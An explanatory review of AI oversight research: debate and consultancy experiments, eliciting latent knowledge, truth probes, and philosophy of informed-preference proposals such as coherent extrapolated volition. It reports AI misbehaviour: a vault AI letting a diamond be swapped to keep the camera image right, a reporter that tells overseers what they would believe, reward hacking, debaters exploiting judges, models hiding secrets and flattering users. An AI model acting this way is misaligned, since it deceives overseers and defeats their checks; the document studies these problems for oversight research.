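| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They asked for many specific facts before asking for an answer, put the same question to a fresh copy of the model, and requested quotations that they could look up. But when their combined vote was at the highest confidence on the scale, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Most people who delegate a task don't get this feedback. Each result comes from only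 four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task who did too well without help.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read, though they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the advisers were students from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI advisers. In both experiments the judge chose between two answers.

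| Experiment | Judge alone | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as adviser | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate did not help with GPT-4 in the earlier experiment, partly because the model was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants lied better and fooled judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can present that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side failed to use something important.

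Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, for instance by having a model write several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The debate result is encouraging, given Goldman's worry that a debate may only show who is better at debating. Together, the results suggest that training a single adviser to please people is riskier than training two to compete.

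Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of an AI assistant resembles consultancy. But a good assistant gives wrong answers much less than half the time. Michael and colleagues' judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant lied, which implies about 88% when the consultant was honest. If they reacted the same way to a consultant who was honest 90% of the time, they would be right about 85% of the time, roughly as often as the judges of debates. If they believed everything the consultant said, they would be right 90% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser is often wrong or has a reason to mislead.

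The advisers in these experiments also had an unusual advantage. They had read a text that the judge had not, and could settle many disputes with a genuine quotation. An expert's advantage over a layperson is often a better understanding of the subject, which is harder to demonstrate with a quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

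### Newer tests

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people, on whether debate can change minds about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments each, and chose again.

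Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The improvement is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges ended up only modestly better than chance. Judges who read debates also started lower, so they had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

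AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Discussion among judges sometimes made their judgments worse. In panels of similar judges, minorities that were right abandoned their belief more often than minorities that were wrong corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the reverse was true.

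All these methods probably work less well as the gap in ability widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

Debate can improve training even when it is imperfect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate, with a weaker AI model as judge, reduced *reward hacking* compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores by exploiting faults in how its work is judged. According to Carro and colleagues, debate training in another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

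Advisers do not have to take opposing sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two expert models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they work together to find the correct answer, and a weaker judge consults them. Neither model has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject, and the judge can focus on the points where they disagree. However, if both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to resolve.

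### Critiques and smaller questions

A judge can also get help without a full debate. In a *critique*, an AI system points out a possible flaw in an answer, and a person decides whether the flaw is real. The critique may also contain a mistake too subtle for the person to notice, so another agent could criticise the critique, and so on. Irving and colleagues describe debate as the natural limit of this process.

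Another method is *decomposition*, which divides a hard question into easier ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a task into parts that each take a manageable time. Irving and colleagues compare debate with *amplification*, which trains an AI system on answers that a person assembles from the system's answers to smaller questions. With amplification, the person could find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, through about ten levels of comparisons. In a debate, Bob only has to name one place that is better than Alice's. Debate also doesn't require the person to think of the right smaller questions, which someone who doesn't know the field may be unable to do.

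### The question the judge did not ask

All these methods start from a question that somebody has asked. Debaters can raise facts the judge had never considered, like the passport, if those facts help one side win, but they have no reason to mention a problem that doesn't affect the answer. If the music school owner asks whether parents see the right lessons in her app, both debaters can truthfully say yes, and neither gains by adding that strangers can read the database. If she asks whether the app is ready to release, a debater can win by showing that anyone could download a child's address.

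Broad questions are especially useful to people who don't know what to ask. They are also harder to judge, because the debating agents can raise many more objections and the person has to decide how much each one matters. The person might still ask about the wrong thing. Someone who asks which of two apps is better won't learn from the debate that a shared calendar would have been enough, unless the rules let the agents challenge the question.

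In 13% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the question rested on a false assumption or the official answer was plainly wrong. The judges could try to guess what the question's writer had meant, since that determined the official answer. When a delegator asks her own question, the right interpretation depends on her situation, her goals and why she is asking. Michael and colleagues suggest that the agents could ask her about these before committing to an answer, but warn that agents could also use that conversation to talk her into a version of the question whose answer would work against her.

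*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. Better debaters could make a judge's answers more accurate without making her better at choosing what to ask.

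## The diamond in the vault: asking for a fact one cannot observe

Even someone who knows exactly what to ask may be unable to check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with a woman who keeps a diamond in an automated vault. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for her to operate, so an AI system runs it, and she sees only what a camera shows her. The researchers wanted to know how she could get the system to tell her whether the diamond is still there.

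The system contains a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the owner would rate highest. She can't understand most of the sequences, so she rates them by their predicted footage.

The owner wants to keep the diamond safe, but the system searches only for actions that keep a picture of a diamond on her screen. Stopping a burglar achieves this, and so does letting him replace the diamond with a glass copy. If the swap is more likely to produce the right picture, the system will choose it. An agent has the same incentive when raters see only its log. Extra cameras would make the owner harder to fool, but a more capable system might get around those too, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid a permanent arms race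 between people and their own AI.

They propose asking the predictor instead. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the swap, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. This is *latent knowledge*, which a model uses but does not show in its output. Developers could add a *reporter*, another part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" when the owner asks whether the diamond will still be there, she can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

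### Two reporters with the same record

Developers would have to train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened. The first three rows of this table are such cases, and the columns on the right show how two possible reporters would answer "Is the diamond there?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar fails to get in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
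| He takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| He tapes a crude photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No |
| He leaves a perfect copy | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

The *direct translator* answers from what the predictor has represented. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. They disagree only in the last row, which people can't label correctly because they would be fooled too. If such a case got into the training data, its label would be wrong and training would favour the human simulator.

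Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the people giving feedback are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. Then no method that judges an AI only by its behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, because one that predicts their verdicts scores just as well. If they instead make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible on the training objective will be dishonest.

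The main theorem shows that training may produce the wrong reporter, but not how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that inspect the AI's internal workings, or that favour one kind of reporter when two have the same score.

### Looking for a tiebreaker

Christiano and colleagues tested such methods on paper. One person proposed a training strategy, and another tried to describe a possible world in which it would produce the human simulator. They rejected a strategy if they found even one such world, however unlikely, because they wanted a method that would still work on systems far more capable than people.

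*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* begins with ways to get better labels. Someone who secretly plans the tampering knows what happened even when observers don't, so her labels would expose a reporter that only repeats what observers believe. But a reporter could still pass by simulating the best-informed person available. AI advisers could make that person better informed, but even if methods like debate worked perfectly, the vault's AI might disable the camera by exploiting some fact about transistors that people had not learned.

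They then considered penalties on how the reporter works, to decide between two reporters that both make no errors. A penalty on complexity looks promising because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes a million lines of code and the dictionary takes one line for every thousand parts of the predictor. Once the predictor has more than a billion parts, the dictionary is longer and the penalty favours the simulator.

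A penalty on computation time might do better, because the simulator has to reason through the footage as a person would, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion parts could also be slow, and simulating a person may be quick if the training cases are easy to interpret. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the others, because a clever choice of training cases might make the simulator slower than the translator.

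Another strategy is to check whether answers are consistent across cases. Suppose a burglar hangs a printed screen in front of the camera in two nearly identical cases, and the screen tears in one of them. A human simulator reports tampering only in the case with the tear, so someone who compared the two might become suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that also predicts these checks and gives whichever answers would pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. If finding these answers took more computation than answering honestly, a penalty on computation would favour honesty. They think finding them would be easy in some possible worlds, but admit that their argument is far from conclusive.

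In 2021, Christiano estimated that there was about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem can be solved. The counterexamples show that these strategies are not guaranteed to work, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training tends to produce a human simulator.

### Tests on real models

No experiment can fully reproduce the vault, because someone has to know the right answers to score the results. Researchers therefore test methods on facts that people can check, and either withhold the labels or train a model to answer wrongly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports an encouraging early result with models that learned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, could still usually recover the right answer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement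 Tampering* (2023) comes closer to the vault, with datasets for testing whether developers can detect interference with their measurements. Simple methods helped but left considerable room for improvement.

The vault's owner can label only easy cases, so it matters whether a probe trained on them works on harder ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on statements that listed five cities. They measured how often a probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. This probe scored 0.57, while one trained directly on five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's internal activity did distinguish true from false in the harder cases, but the probe trained on easy ones mostly missed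 this difference. The models tested had at most nine billion parameters, and larger ones may represent truth more uniformly.

A method can also pick out something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use labels only from easier tasks, or none at all. When the task was to sort public statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On mathematics problems, performance fell when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, so an opinion can stand out more than the truth. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly.

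Methods that use no labels also have trouble with personal tastes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) imagined a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. The model was not told about the preference and did no better than chance. A method that finds whatever concept is most prominent in the model will not find a preference peculiar to one person.

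Other researchers have studied models that conceal information they have learned. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. Many of their methods helped an auditor guess the secret. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used models that Chinese developers had trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. These models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones. Training them on honest answers about unrelated subjects made them more truthful, though no method removed every falsehood. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model detected the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

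Developers can also tell a model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for judging simple sums correctly, but also for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each training prompt stated how much the evaluator favoured agreement. Afterwards they told the model that its evaluator did not favour agreement at all, which no training prompt had stated. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the distinction. The method also requires developers to describe how their evaluators go wrong, which they cannot do for mistakes they are unaware of.

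All these tests relax the worst-case problem in another way. Christiano and colleagues also wanted a method that works when an AI's concepts do not match human ones, but the tests concern cities, sums, recorded history and other things for which people already have concepts, and the models learned from human writing. None of the models was choosing actions to make a camera show the right picture.

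### When a concept has no counterpart

John Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People's wants concern things in their own model of the world, most of which they infer rather than see. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks which he prefers. In one, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures do not show it, so he ranks the two worlds about equally. As in the vault, the thing he cares about is real, but he cannot see it. Wentworth adds that what people care about might not correspond to anything in the AI's model, or even in the physical world.

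Friedl and colleagues set that possibility aside by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same list of variables. One of their examples is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later inferred another planet, Vulcan, from irregularities in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularities without it. If someone asked an AI to photograph Vulcan, the AI could answer that there is no such planet.

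Other concepts are harder to translate into a newer theory. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid called *caloric*, which flowed from hot things to cold ones and which nothing could create or destroy. In 1824, Sadi Carnot compared the caloric in a steam engine to the water driving a mill, all of which flows out at the bottom. Suppose an engine owner of that time could ask an AI that knows modern physics to make sure his engine loses no caloric.

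The AI's model contains heat and entropy, which changes by the heat that flows divided by the temperature. When hot iron cools in a bucket of water, the water gains as much heat as the iron loses, so heat behaves like caloric, but total entropy rises. An ideal engine that absorbs 100 units of heat at 400 kelvin and releases 75 at 300 kelvin turns the other 25 into work. In this case entropy behaves like caloric and heat does not, because the engine releases as much entropy as it absorbs (100/400 = 75/300).

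"Caloric" has no correct translation, and asking the owner which of the two he meant would not help, since he has never distinguished them. The AI could ask what he wants the caloric for. If he wants more work from each ton of coal, that goal still makes sense under the new theory. But people value some things for their own sake, such as a friend's happiness, and then there may be no further goal to use if the AI's model has different concepts.

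The diamond is a fairly safe case, because learning that it consists of carbon atoms doesn't change what its owner wants. Christiano and colleagues found mismatches between everyday objects and atoms useful as examples, but thought such deep differences in physics were unlikely in practice. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which some of a network's computation has no short explanation in human terms.

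### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Such mismatches should be rarer if the structure of the world leads all learners to the same concepts. Wentworth himself has explored this idea, which he calls natural abstractions. For neural networks, the best-known version is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

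To test this, researchers give two networks the same items and compare the lists of numbers each network uses to represent them. One measure compares each item's nearest neighbours. If one network places "otter" closest to "beaver", "seal" and "weasel", and the other places it closest to "beaver", "seal" and "duck", two of the three neighbours match. Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities at once.

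*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between networks and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the fact that larger networks can score higher by chance. The growth in overall similarity then largely disappeared, though larger networks still agreed more about which inputs are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity, so whether networks converge in this broader sense remains open.

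Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a measure of overall similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models have no concepts to share, so a high score is poor evidence of shared concepts. The trained models were similar mainly in how they processed their input, and much less in how they reasoned about it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that networks may converge on the same spurious correlation, so agreement does not prove they have recovered the structure of reality.

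*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, for most of the four models it covers, similarities look more like shared statistics of the training text than a universal set of concepts. This would still reassure someone who delegates to a language model, because the model has learned human concepts from human writing, whether or not every learner would find them. It would be less reassuring about a system that learned mostly from sensors or its own experiments, as the vault's predictor might.

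Even if the predictor has the concept of a diamond in a vault, developers still have to train the reporter to use it. A capable predictor that has observed people would probably also have a concept of what the owner believes. Both concepts fit every label the owner can give, so training could teach the reporter to answer questions about the diamond by reporting what she would believe.

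## Asking for what one would want if one knew more

The vault's owner knows what she wants and lacks only a fact. A man with cancer may not know which treatments exist, how well they work, or how he would feel about living with their effects. He could ask an AI system for "the treatment I would choose if I understood the evidence" instead of describing a good treatment himself. This request covers options he has never heard of, which no list of his own requirements could do. But it relies on a hypothetical version of him who understands the evidence, and philosophers have argued for decades about what such a person could tell us.

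### The informed self

Richard Brandt in 1979 and Peter Railton in 1986 tied a person's good to what they would want if fully informed. They were responding to a problem with the simplest desire-based view, on which something is good for people if they want it. Someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so wanting it can't be enough to make it good for them.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the conditions on the informed self accumulated. The informed self has to know about every life open to the person, be able to understand that information, have experienced those lives, and reason well about means and ends. A self who meets these conditions may have little in common with the actual person. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to tackle a hard one, that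 is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. Railton's solution was to ask what the informed self would want the actual person to want, given that person's situation. The informed self then acts as an adviser, who may love fine wine but see that it would be wasted on the person he is advising.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. The fully informed adviser has to know what each life is like from the inside. If he lives them one after another, his memories of earlier lives change how he experiences later ones. For example, someone who has lived in a dozen cities cannot find out what village life is like for a person who has never left the village. If he instead forgets each life before starting the next, he has to combine verdicts he formed at different times, and these may conflict.

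Connie Rosati raised two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. First, to understand how a blunt man hurts his friends, his adviser must feel for them. The blunt man doesn't, so he may not care what this adviser wants for him. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. Second, it is unclear who the adviser would be. Someone who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one might have no character of his own on which to base a preference.

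Norlin replies that Rosati never shows such an adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options. They might not apply to an account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the version that requires full knowledge by counting people's ideals among their motives, so the adviser can also speak for the person they hope to become. Even an adviser who can't rank whole ways of life, such as a monk's and a sailor's, can still give advice useful in both, such as a warning that a mushroom is poisonous.

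Even a coherent adviser needs some standard for giving advice. Shemmer points out that an informed adviser need not be kind, and that requiring benevolence would be circular, since benevolence means promoting the well-being that the account is supposed to define. Suppose the adviser, who is the person's informed self, converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. He now wants his actual self to convert too, although the actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer suggests that, at a minimum, someone the person has reason to trust must be able to see the justification for the advice. An AI system could meet a version of this requirement by giving reasons that the patient's own doctor can follow.

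In 2005, David Enoch questioned why a theory of what is good for people should appeal to what they would want if they knew more, rather than what they actually want. Replacing a watch's old battery makes the watch more reliable because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If people's desires are what make things good, there is no similar reason to improve the desires. This is a problem for Brandt and Railton's theory, but less of a problem for someone delegating a task. The man with cancer can treat his informed choice as good evidence of what would be best for him without believing that the choice is what makes it best.

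### Choices that change the chooser

More information may not help if the missing knowledge comes only from experience. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) considers the decision to have a child. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so people who choose by imagining what parenthood would be like need at least a rough value for that experience. Paul argues that they cannot have one. She compares them to Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what seeing red is like, so she can't tell whether she will find it joyous or frightening. Parenthood may also replace a person's core preferences, so parents may not value what they valued when they made the decision. Paul concludes that it is not rational to decide by imagining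 what parenthood would be like, whether people choose to have a child or not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects the replies. One is that similar experiences give people partial knowledge, as raising a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. *Expecting the Unexpected*, by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, argues that such knowledge is often enough for a rational choice. It also imagines a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It is reasonable to look, so people can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Kauppinen's *What's So Great About Experience?* argues that people overestimate how much their choices affect their happiness, and that other goods, such as achievement, matter more.

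Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing authentically, because they have not assigned a value to the outcome themselves. A patient who mainly wants to get well may not mind, but he does need reports from people like him. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not assume she has a 50% chance of calling it miraculous. An AI system that predicts how a patient would feel also has to use reports from the right group, and the trait that matters may not be in his records.

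### Versions written for AI

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was his *volition*. He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of all humanity, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

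The AI should use three measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation of what a person would want. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. As distance grows, an extrapolated instruction to do something should lose force much faster than an instruction not to do something. If people's far-off future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle grow too large, it should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down.

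Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc. He meant the whole scheme as a first step that could rewrite itself, so its designers would not need to get everything right. But they would still have to choose the first definition of volition, and he accepted that different definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about a mathematical game. More knowledge could give the hunter new wants, not just reveal what he wanted all along.

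Nick Bostrom's name for the general strategy is *indirect normativity*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he offers it as an answer to the fact that people may not know what they truly want. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes it as specifying a way to specify what we value, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. Bostrom's reason for handing over that work is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in one line:

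U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The meaning of this request depends almost entirely on how one defines "if one knew more". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define precisely a process for working out what a person would want if they knew more. He thought the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

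Christiano later proposed something more modest in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. An agent called Arthur considers each action he could take and predicts how a person called Hugh would rate it from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to describe a good outcome or actually rate anything. But Arthur's choices can be only as good as the weaker of the two could make, since an excellent chess move gets a low rating if Hugh would think it was bad. He hoped to raise that limit by letting the imagined Hugh think for longer, use assistants, or judge thousands of small steps instead of the final move.

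Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to a needless detour and 0 to crossing a bridge that collapses, Arthur takes the detour, because its expected rating rises to about 0.995 while crossing stays at 0.99. Someone who asks for informed approval therefore has to say how the informed judge should treat risk.

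*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which Christiano posted as paulfchristiano, gives Hugh better help. Hugh answers a question with a machine that answers as he would if he had the machine. He is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In symbols,

HCH(q) = Hugh's answer to q when he can put any question to HCH.

A reader objected that many different answers might satisfy this definition, some of them weird. If Hugh simply repeats whatever his copy tells him, every answer satisfies it. One solution is to limit the number of layers of copies, so that the copies at the bottom work alone. If every copy asks two others, ten layers below Hugh contain 2,046 copies. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

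| Proposal | Whose judgement | What improves it | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive | Knowledge, faster thought, growing up together, the wish to be better | When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic |
| Indirect normativity | Whoever the designer picks | Some idealised reflection | The designer must say |
| Approval-directed agent | One overseer | Understanding the situation | After a few hours |
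| HCH | One person | Help from copies | After a chosen number of layers |

### The treatment he would choose

For Christiano, the easy case was a machine that could take his question in ordinary language. Language models can now do that, so the man with cancer can make his request in his own words.

The request settles many of the AI's choices. If the patient wants a herbal cure only because he wrongly thinks it works, the AI should overrule that choice, as with Fred's box. It should also reject any treatment that is worse for him in every respect than another, and consider a clinical trial he has never heard of.

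Suppose, with invented numbers, that two good options remain. Surgery gives him a 90% chance of being free of cancer in five years, but leaves him with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen that empties into a bag. A gentler treatment leaves his bowel intact and gives him an 80% chance. Suppose he values a cancer-free life without a stoma at 1, a cancer-free life with a stoma at s, and a return of the cancer at 0. Surgery is then worth 0.9s to him and the gentler treatment is worth 0.8, so surgery is better if s is above about 0.89.

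| The informed patient | s | Surgery | Gentler treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied the evidence for a few hours | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Also knows what a year with a stoma is like | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Both versions of him understand the survival figures equally well but choose differently. The first is close to the man who asked, but he is judging a life he has only imagined. The second knows that life, partly because living it has changed him. Christiano's few hours point to the gentler treatment, while Railton's "vividly informed" adviser would probably favour surgery. Copies of the patient could together read every trial and still lack the second version's knowledge of that life. If the patient also wishes he cared less about how his body looks, Yudkowsky's proposal would count that wish, which is another reason for surgery.

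Richard Pettigrew handles changing preferences by giving weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. With just these two values for s, surgery is the better option if the present self gets less than about 41% of the weight. The patient has not said what the weight should be, and he can't work it out from the evidence about cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports doubts about whether values held by such different selves can be compared on one scale.

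These disagreements matter only when the options are close. If the gentler treatment worked only half the time, both versions would choose surgery. When the two versions disagree, the AI can tell him so and explain that the choice depends on how he would adapt to a stoma. He could then talk to people who have one.

### A prediction with nothing to compare it to

A patient who asks for the treatment he would choose if he knew more is relying on a prediction about what a better-informed version of himself would want. He can't compare that prediction with the actual choice, whereas if he had described the result he wanted, he could at least compare it with what he got. His later satisfaction is only weak evidence that the prediction was right. If he has surgery and adapts, he may well be glad, but he might have been just as glad with a gentler treatment.

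Predictions of what people would want are easier to check when they assume only a few more hours of learning. A hospital could pick patients at random, give them the evidence and a few hours with a specialist, and compare their choices with the AI's predictions. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, testing 60 patients would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. The Arbital essay similarly suggests that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh. But the test shows only what patients would choose after a few hours, and those choices may still be mistaken.

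Nobody can check a prediction of what a person would want after a thousand years of reflection. Christiano worried that very long reflection might change his priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation, so he preferred a few hours of reflection at his desk under normal conditions. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He saw that a judge who understood too little might veto moral progress even if the prediction was right, because any much better future would contain things that horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

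Yudkowsky had a stricter rule for people helping each other. They should never extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. This is probably the right rule for a medical AI too, since the patient can be asked. It loses some of the benefit, because the AI can't act on a preference the patient would have if he knew more but would reject when asked. The rule also depends on the AI honestly reporting what it knows, which the vault's owner could not assume.

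Modest versions of the indirect request, such as asking a coding agent for production-ready code or showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a model's advice, have already helped. Neither method requires an account of the ideal self, because the first only adds knowledge of professional standards and the second only adds a view of what happens next.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no refinement of people's preferences can fully align a highly capable AI. Facts about what people choose, or would choose, don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may also have no common scale, and a rule for resolving conflicts between them is itself a value that people can dispute. The argument applies to Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated. But doctors and patients face the same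 conflicts and still have to choose a treatment, so the argument is a stronger objection to guaranteeing alignment than to asking people what they would want if they knew more. Spizzirri likewise describes such methods as limited rather than useless.

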